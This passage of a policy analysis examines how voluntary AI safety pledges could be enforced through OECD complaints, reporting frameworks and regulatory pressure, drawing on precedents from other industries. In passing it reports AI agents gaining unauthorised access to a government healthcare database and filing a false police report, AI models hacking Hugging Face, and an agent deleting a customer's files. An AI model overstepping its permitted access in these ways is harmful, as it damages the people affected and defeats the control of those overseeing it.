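The November lawsuit by Public Citizen and three other groups also describes incidents that might make good NCP complaints, because a complainant could point to something that had actually gone wrong. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to police in Philadelphia. A complainant could reasonably ask Australia's NCP to take the lead on the database incident.

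### A complaint about a missing safety report

Suppose a European NGO complains that an American developer promised a safety report with every major model, then released a major model without one. Critics accused Google of something similar in 2025.

NCPs apply the OECD Guidelines and do not enforce a company's own promises, so the NGO would first have to link the developer's promises to the Guidelines. It could do this through the AI guidance, under which companies should publish information on how they have carried out their voluntary commitments. The NGO could argue that the developer had not done so, and had also not given the public meaningful information about a significant release.

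#### Which NCP would lead

The US NCP would probably lead, because the NCP in the country where a company is headquartered usually does, and only the developer's head office could change its policy on safety reports. The US NCP also received 16% of all complaints filed between 2023 and 2025, more than any other NCP.

This would put the NGO at a disadvantage, because the US NCP has said that it does not judge companies' conduct. The NGO might do better to file in the Netherlands or Britain, where NCPs issue determinations. The Dutch NCP handled the complaint against Uber, which has its headquarters in San Francisco but runs its international business from Amsterdam. The NGO would therefore have a stronger case in a country where the developer has a large office. The NCPs would decide among themselves which of them handles the complaint, and the NGO could only try to persuade them.

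#### What would count as evidence

The NGO could easily prove that the report was missing by producing the text of the promise, the model's release date and a dated copy of the developer's website. Showing that the omission mattered would be harder. The best evidence would be that many people were using the model and that a similar one had shown dangerous abilities in tests. An NCP might still ask for proof of harm, although the Guidelines cover potential harm as well as actual harm.

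The developer could argue that the release was only experimental, or that a report would reveal commercial secrets. The OECD says companies generally should not have to disclose information that may endanger their competitive position. That could justify leaving details out of a report, but hardly justifies publishing no report.

A more serious difficulty is that the developer might publish the report before the NCP decides whether to accept the complaint. Google and xAI each published a late model card within about six weeks in 2025, so either could have told an NCP during its initial assessment that the problem was already solved. The NGO should therefore complain about a practice of releasing models first and reporting later, and cite several models as evidence.

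#### Whether the developer would attend

Fewer than half of accepted complaints reach mediation, but a developer would have some reason to attend in this case, because the NGO's request would take little extra work to meet. The developer has presumably tested the model already, and could settle by promising to publish future reports on release day.

The developer's lawyers might still advise against attending talks, because an admission that a report was missing could help California to fine the company under SB 53. Keeping the talks confidential would reduce that risk but not remove it. If the US NCP led, the developer would probably stay away, because it could refuse without facing an adverse ruling. It would be more likely to attend if the Dutch or British NCP led.

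#### What the final statement could contain

The NGO would very likely get recommendations even if the developer refused to take part. In 2025 NCPs made recommendations in 96% of the final statements issued after the parties failed to agree, up from 75% in 2024. An NCP could recommend that the developer publish each report by the time the model is released and state in advance which models need one. It could also ask the developer to explain what it had left out of a report and why.

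A Dutch or British statement could add a determination that the developer had not followed the Guidelines.

### Too slow for any one model

At the 2025 average of 29 months, a complaint filed in December 2026 would end in May 2029, and any follow-up would probably come a year later.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, it would release about 14 more models while the NCP was considering the complaint. Google took about eight months to get from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, and even at that rate it would release three or four new models in that time.

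A faster National Contact Point (NCP) would help only a little. Even if it finished within the Guidelines' target of 12 to 14 months, most users would probably have switched to a newer model by then. The complaint would come too late to warn them about the model that prompted it, so its value would depend on changing how the developer reports on later models.

### What a complaint could still achieve

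The final statement would be a public record, written by a government office after inviting both sides to give their accounts. Allegations that developers have broken their safety promises now come mostly from campaign groups, which companies can dismiss as hostile. An NCP is harder to dismiss this way, particularly if it makes a determination.

Investors could use that record. The OECD guidance suggests that they question developers about risks, file shareholder resolutions, vote against directors and, if nothing else works, sell their shares. Anthropic's shareholders can now put this sort of pressure on the company.

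Some evidence suggests that investors can get companies to publish more. The OECD describes a coalition of investors that contacted 44 technology companies starting in 2022, concentrating on those with no public AI principles. By 2023, another 14 companies had announced principles, bringing the total to 47 of the 150 companies in the benchmark the investors used. The OECD says the investors contributed to this, but many companies were publishing such principles at the time anyway. Principles are also easy to write. A report on tests that a developer has already done is easy to write too, so the investors' campaign is a fair precedent for the hypothetical complaint, but not for one that asks a developer to delay a model.

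Government buyers could ask for the missing report before signing a contract. The OECD recommends that organisations using AI check how their suppliers manage risk, and an NCP's statement would give them a specific question to ask. But the OECD also acknowledges that customers may find it difficult or impossible to leave a developer of general-purpose AI because there are so few. Governments can also require safety reports in their contracts without waiting for a complaint.

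The recommendations might matter most to other developers. The OECD does not define "meaningful information" or a "significant" release, so the first NCP to apply those words to a frontier model would have to define them. Its interpretation would not bind anyone, but later complainants could cite it, and companies would find it harder to call a widely used model experimental.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

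The OECD also collects safety information directly from developers. In 2023 the G7 group of wealthy democracies agreed the Hiroshima code, a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The G7 later asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations applied it, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024).

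The result was a questionnaire, launched in February 2025 and based on the code's 11 actions. It covers subjects such as risk assessment and incident reporting, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first set came from 19 organisations, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* now puts the first round at 25 reports. Participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as telecommunications companies and research institutions, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a second version designed partly to attract smaller firms.

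Nobody outside the company appears to check its answers. Organisations must attest that their information is accurate to the best of their knowledge, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the OECD lists participants but stresses that listing is not an endorsement or certification. Early members of Responsible Care also assessed themselves, and their pollution fell no faster than that of other chemical companies.

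| | NCP complaint | Hiroshima report |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | Anyone with a complaint | The company |
| Which companies it covers | Multinationals operating in or from 52 countries | Those that volunteer |
| Who examines the company's account | The NCP, if it accepts the complaint | Nobody, as far as is known |
| Timing | 29 months on average | Every year |
| What the public gets | A final statement, sometimes with a determination | The company's own answers |

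An NGO could use a Hiroshima report as evidence in an NCP complaint. If a developer had told the OECD that it publishes safety tests with every major model, the NGO could compare that answer with what the developer did. The developer could also cite its report as a sign of good practice, because the OECD's AI guidance links most of its six steps to parts of the Hiroshima code. It lists no such link for the sixth step, putting right any harm.

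## What separates the codes that worked, and what this predicts for AI

The voluntary codes with the best records, the Bangladesh Accord and INPO's programme for nuclear plants, both had expert inspectors and a serious penalty for companies that ignored them. Most other codes lacked at least one of these.

### The codes side by side

| Code | Precision | Outside checks | Penalty | Cost of complying | Who bears the harm | Members | Threat of a law | Measured effect |
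|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Guidelines | Low | Only after a complaint | Mostly publicity | Varies | Workers and communities | None; they address all multinationals in or from 52 countries | Low | 13% of closed complaints end in agreement; wider effect unknown |
| Responsible Care | Low | Compulsory only from 2005 | Expulsion, unused by 2000 | High for pollution, lower for accidents | Neighbours, though companies share the cost of accidents | 130 to 160 firms in the 1990s | High after Bhopal | No cut in pollution; perhaps fewer accidents |
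| UN Global Compact | Low | None | Removal for not reporting | Low to join, high to live up to | Workers and communities | Over 10,000 | Low | More policies and replies to critics, no fewer serious problems |
| Clothing brands' own codes | Medium | Short audits | Lost orders, at some brands | High for suppliers | Workers | Usually one brand each | Low | Little improvement from audits alone |
| Bangladesh Accord | High | Independent engineers | Lost orders for suppliers, arbitration for brands | High | Workers | About 200 brands | Unclear | 91% of first repairs done in ten years |
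| INPO | High | Its own staff and engineers from other plants | Dearer insurance, pressure on directors | High, partly repaid | The public and the companies | Every US operator | High | Automatic shutdowns fell from seven a year to under one, with no comparison group |
| White House pledges (2023) | Mostly low | None | None | Mostly low | Mostly outsiders | 16 | High at first, then low | Wang and colleagues scored disclosure at about 53% |
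| Seoul pledges (2024) | Firm deadline, self-chosen limits | None | None at first | Low to publish, high to hold back a model | Mostly outsiders | 20 | Moderate | 12 frameworks by late 2025, three of them older than the pledge |
| EU disinformation code | Low in 2018, higher from 2022 | Yearly audits from 2025 | Fines under a related law | Moderate | The public | Four at the start | High | More disclosure, no clear fall in disinformation |

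The entries for cost and threat are rough judgements, because nobody has measured either in the same way across industries.

Companies mostly did what the penalty or the inspection covered, and little more. The Global Compact removed companies that failed to report, so companies filed reports. Responsible Care's auditors checked whether members had management systems, and they did. Factories under the Accord made the repairs on the engineers' lists, which did not include boilers for years.

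Inspections achieved little without a penalty. Social auditors checked clothing factories against fairly detailed lists, but Gap's suppliers improved after a failed audit only once Gap had threatened them with consequences. Expelling members may also help an industry code. Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programmes, covering more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members who broke the rules. With only four programmes, the idea that expulsion kept polluters away is little more than a plausible guess, and Lenox presents it as speculation.

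Government inspectors can also make a voluntary promise more reliable. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors, and less likely to keep it if they had poor compliance records. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short) found that plants that promised to police themselves had fewer incidents that released toxic substances, but the evidence was strong only among plants with clean records. A company's past conduct therefore helps predict whether it will keep its next promise.

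Nine codes are far too few to separate the effects of seven features. The Accord and INPO both followed disasters, which might explain their success better than inspections do. But Responsible Care also followed a disaster and did not reduce pollution. A small membership can't be enough, since the White House and Seoul pledges also had few members. INPO has no non-members to compare its members with. In Bangladesh, the Alliance's factories made about as many repairs as the Accord's, even though the Alliance had no contract that unions could enforce.

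The evidence on penalties and inspections is stronger because some studies, such as the Gap study and Boudreau's randomised trial, make comparisons within a single programme.

### When a company keeps a promise

A simple condition fits most of this record. A company keeps a promise when:

*cost of keeping it < chance of discovery × loss that follows + the company's own benefit*

The cost includes any advantage the company gives up to rivals. The loss might be a fine, a cancelled contract or a worse reputation. The company's own benefit is whatever the precaution saves it, such as the cost of an accident.

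In an invented example, a developer has promised to publish a safety report with every major model. Each report costs $1 million in staff time but saves the company $0.5 million by helping customers avoid mistakes. If the company leaves one out, there is a 95% chance that people notice, and the bad publicity then costs $5 million. Publishing is therefore worth 0.95 × 5 + 0.5 = $5.25 million, far more than the $1 million it costs. The company would publish even if the bad publicity cost only $1 million (0.95 + 0.5 = $1.45 million).

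A company might still publish its report late. If critics lose interest once the report appears, a delay of a few weeks does the company almost no harm and lets it launch the model sooner. Google and xAI did roughly this in 2025.

Now suppose the developer has promised to hold back a model until its safeguards are ready, which will take three months. Waiting costs the company $1.5 billion in sales and another $1.5 billion from customers who move to rivals. The company judges its own safeguards, so outsiders have only a 20% chance of discovering that it released the model too soon. Discovery would cost it $2 billion. Waiting also saves $0.5 billion by preventing incidents that would hurt the company itself. Keeping the promise is therefore worth 0.2 × $2 billion + $0.5 billion = $0.9 billion and costs $3 billion, so the company breaks it.

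| What changes (amounts in $ billion) | Cost of waiting | Chance of discovery | Loss that follows | Value of keeping the promise | Does the company wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 20% | 2 | 0.9 | No |
| Auditors check the safeguards | 3.0 | 90% | 2 | 2.3 | No |
| The penalty is five times larger | 3.0 | 20% | 10 | 2.5 | No |
| Auditors and the larger penalty | 3.0 | 90% | 10 | 9.5 | Yes |
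| Rivals wait too | 1.5 | 20% | 2 | 0.9 | No |
| Rivals wait and auditors check | 1.5 | 90% | 2 | 2.3 | Yes |

With these numbers, neither auditors nor a larger penalty is enough alone, but together they are more than enough, because the expected loss is the chance of discovery times the penalty. This may be why certification did so little for Responsible Care, where a bad audit had few consequences.

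The answer can also depend on how rivals respond. In the last two rows, they are assumed to stop waiting as soon as one company breaks its promise. If they kept waiting instead, a company that released early could take their customers, and the temptation to release early might be as strong as before.

California's maximum fine of $1 million would make no difference to a $3 billion decision. The EU's power to withdraw a model from the market could matter much more. If a model were withdrawn soon after release, the company would gain few sales by releasing early, so it would lose less by waiting.

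A company that causes a catastrophe can lose no more than it is worth. Thomas points out that developers will discount their liability for a catastrophe because they could not pay for it. A company worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion in damage could lose at most a tenth of the damage. Insurance would cover little of the rest. Thomas notes that the entire pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million.

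The condition leaves out many motives. Executives may keep an expensive promise because they believe in it, and staff may refuse to work on a model they think is dangerous. Counting these motives as part of the company's own benefit would let the condition explain any decision after the fact, so it is useful only if someone estimates the costs and benefits before the company decides.

### Promises that prevent a law

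Companies can also use a promise to stop a law from passing. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a three-stage game. Companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public then decides whether to pay to organise a campaign for a law. If it does, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. Companies can avoid the last stage by cutting just enough pollution that a campaign is no longer worth its cost.

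In a simplified version, suppose a law would bring the public benefits worth 100, and a campaign for it would cost 40 and succeed 80% of the time. If companies do nothing, the campaign is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80, twice what it costs. If they voluntarily provide benefits worth 50, the law would add only 50 more, and the campaign would be worth 0.8 × 50 = 40, the same as its cost. The public then gains nothing by organising, so companies have no reason to do more.

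The public gets half of what the law would have brought, but it is no worse off than if it had campaigned, because a campaign would on average have left it with the same 50 after costs (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 − 40). This result depends on people being able to see what companies have done. If companies can make worthless precautions look valuable, they can prevent a law without providing much in return.

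Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found some support for the model in American data. They took higher membership in conservation groups as a sign of a stronger threat of regulation, and found that toxic releases fell faster in states where membership was higher. But those states may also have had greener customers or stricter officials.

#### When the threat fades

If the chance of passing the law drops from 80% to 50%, the benefits companies need to provide in this example fall from 50 to 20. At 40%, they don't need to provide any. Voluntary action therefore falls much faster than the threat, and can disappear while a law is still quite possible.

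The model assumes that companies cannot undo their voluntary cuts, which is realistic for a factory that has installed new equipment, but an AI developer can rewrite a safety framework at any time. We should therefore expect AI pledges to weaken soon after the threat of a law does. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) similarly warns that voluntary cooperation depends on political continuity. Thirteen months after President Trump took office, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it cited competition as well as weak regulation, so the timing fits the model but doesn't prove it.

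Threats may also be better at getting companies to sign than at getting them to act. Short and Toffel found that plants were more likely to keep their promises when they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions. Perhaps companies that sign under pressure do only enough to relieve it, or perhaps regulators threaten the companies least willing to change.

#### The threat in December 2026

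The threat of an American law is growing again. In July 2026 members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a Democratic congressman proposed adding rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Senate negotiators wanted to go further and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

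Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). President Trump could still veto a bill, but the pre-emption model predicts that developers will offer more voluntary restraint in early 2027 than in early 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had both slowed some work before the end of 2026, though the hack gave them reason to do so whatever Congress did.

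Legal advice may have the opposite effect. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a note to clients, the law firm WilmerHale expects more investigations by Congress and tells companies to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments". It also advises them to check that their commitments match what they tell regulators. Companies that follow this advice may promise less but keep a larger share of what they promise.

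The pre-emption model also depends on companies wanting to avoid regulation, yet Axios reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all want outsiders to test frontier models before release. They may think the risks justify it. A law would also bind their rivals, so being careful would put them at less of a competitive disadvantage. Both the House bill and the Senate draft are meant to replace differing state rules with national ones, so a developer could support a federal law partly to avoid stricter state laws.

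### How far the comparison applies to AI

Many researchers have looked to other industries for lessons about AI. Simpson and colleagues drew four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* suggests borrowing from finance, cybersecurity and environmental management. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear technology.

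Others think these comparisons are misleading. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, argue that the nuclear comparison distorts the debate about regulation. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology. Hatz cites critics who add that software is harder to track than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that countries disagree about AI's risks.

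These are good reasons to doubt that an agency could control AI the way the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material. They matter less for corporate promises, because a company has the same incentive to break an expensive promise whether it sells chemicals or software. Hatz also sensibly points out that a difference between two cases can make comparing them useful, if it shows why a policy would fail.

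Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down* attacks proposals to copy the brokerage regulator FINRA for AI, because the companies FINRA supervises fund it. The newsletter cites law professor Andrew Tuch, who read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013 and found only 18 sanctioned investment bankers. The low count could reflect little misconduct rather than weak enforcement, but FINRA's record doesn't guarantee that an AI version would be strict.

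#### Differences that may help

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier AI developers, while Thomas notes that FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms. With so few developers, each can watch the others closely. Large training runs are also hard to hide. If recent trends continue, the biggest runs in 2030 will use about five gigawatts of power, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). A pause in training might therefore be easier to verify than the quality of a company's safeguards, although outsiders would still need to know what the machines were running.

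Staff at AI companies are unusually willing to speak out. Researchers have publicly criticised rival developers, and some have resigned over safety. Clothing workers who told an auditor the truth could lose their jobs, but a well-known AI researcher can probably find another job quickly. Broken promises are therefore more likely to be discovered, especially those that outsiders cannot check. Staff are less reliable as a check when they own shares that would lose value in a scandal.

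Public scrutiny of AI developers is also stronger than it was in most of the older industries. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*, a study of diesel pollution, found that small American trucking companies felt very little public pressure. AI developers are famous, and people can tell them apart, which they could not do with chemical companies. A broken promise should therefore hurt the company that broke it more than its rivals. But Lenox distinguishes telling companies apart from judging how well each one behaves. Most people cannot judge how safe a model is, so they may blame the best-known developer when a less famous one is more careless.

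#### Differences that may hurt

AI changes much faster than a chemical plant does. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that this makes checks before release "a moving target", and that experts disagree more about what to measure in AI than in medicine or aviation. Speed also limits what a regulator can do. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for compulsory government testing under which a developer could release its model if the testers missed their deadline, so an agency with too few staff to finish on time would not delay the release.

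Developers also have much more to hide from one another than nuclear operators did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for rigorous outside audits of frontier companies, but notes that many industries accepted such checks only after serious incidents. The United States began requiring approval of new drugs after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation was a partial exception, as its leaders supported federal rules in 1926 because they thought the industry could not grow without public confidence. AI companies might decide the same, but hundreds of millions of people already use their products without such rules.

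Without an outside verifier, a developer's promises about its own safeguards are hard to believe. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) found that frontier companies' voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design of the arrangements it compared. *Beyond Training* (2026) assessed four ways of governing AI systems in use and rated self-regulation the weakest, mainly because some measures need a trusted certifier. It found that self-regulation had an advantage only in keeping a model's written reasoning open to monitoring. External auditors and the planned standards authority could provide some of the missing verification if they are independent of the companies and publish what they find.

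Rivalry between states played little part in the older codes. Clothing brands could not plausibly argue that installing fire doors in Dhaka factories would help a hostile power overtake their country, but AI developers do argue this about pausing, and some officials agree. An international agreement would address that concern, but history suggests that one would be difficult to reach. Hatz describes how the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, in part because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. China could see a pause led by American companies in the same way.

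Finally, most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who have no dealings with its developer, as with pollution. Companies do bear some of the harm, for instance when an agent deletes a customer's files. A company has much less to gain from preventing a biological attack by someone who used its model, unless people could trace the attack to the company.

### Predictions

These differences make it easier to hold companies to promises that outsiders can see, and harder to hold them to long delays. The predictions below cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, through the end of 2027. They assume no new American law lets a regulator block models.

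| Type of pledge | Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing | All three publish a safety report within two months of releasing each flagship model | 90% | A flagship model goes more than two months without a report |
| Testing | They test every flagship for dangerous abilities before release, but run full uplift trials on fewer than half | 75% | One of them skips the tests, or at least half of the flagships get a full trial |
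| Securing weights | They limit access to unreleased weights to staff who need it | 70% | An audit, lawsuit or leak shows that one of them routinely did not |
| Delaying release | None keeps a finished flagship from all customers for over three months while a rival sells a comparable model, unless a government insists | 75% | One of them does so voluntarily |
| Pausing development | None delays pretraining its next frontier model for over three months on its own initiative | 85% | One of them does so while its rivals carry on |

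The pledge to publish is the most likely to be kept because reports cost little to produce, anyone can see when one is missing, and California now requires them. This prediction doesn't cover the quality of the reports, since a company could keep the pledge with a report that leaves out the most worrying results.

Whether companies will keep their testing pledges is less certain because some tests take longer than others. A company can quickly put difficult biology questions to a model, and it wants the results for its own purposes. An uplift trial may take longer than the time between two model releases. A company in a hurry will probably skip the trial and rely on the questions.

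Companies have their own strong reason to protect their model weights, so their pledge to do so is more reliable than its low disclosure scores suggest. It is also the hardest pledge to check. If no breach becomes public by the end of 2027, that will be only weak evidence that companies kept the pledge, because outsiders might not have heard about one. Even a company that kept it might not be able to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its weights.

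Short delays to a release are quite likely, particularly after a bad test or a public incident. OpenAI held back two models in 2026, but neither decision kept it out of the market for long. A delay of more than three months is unlikely when a rival has a comparable model, because it would give the rival time to release a better one and take customers who might not come back. A company with a large lead could wait longer.

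A long pause in development is the least likely because it costs the most and gives the company little that a shorter one would not. Anthropic's current delay is the most likely counterexample, because it would exceed three months if extended past February 2027.
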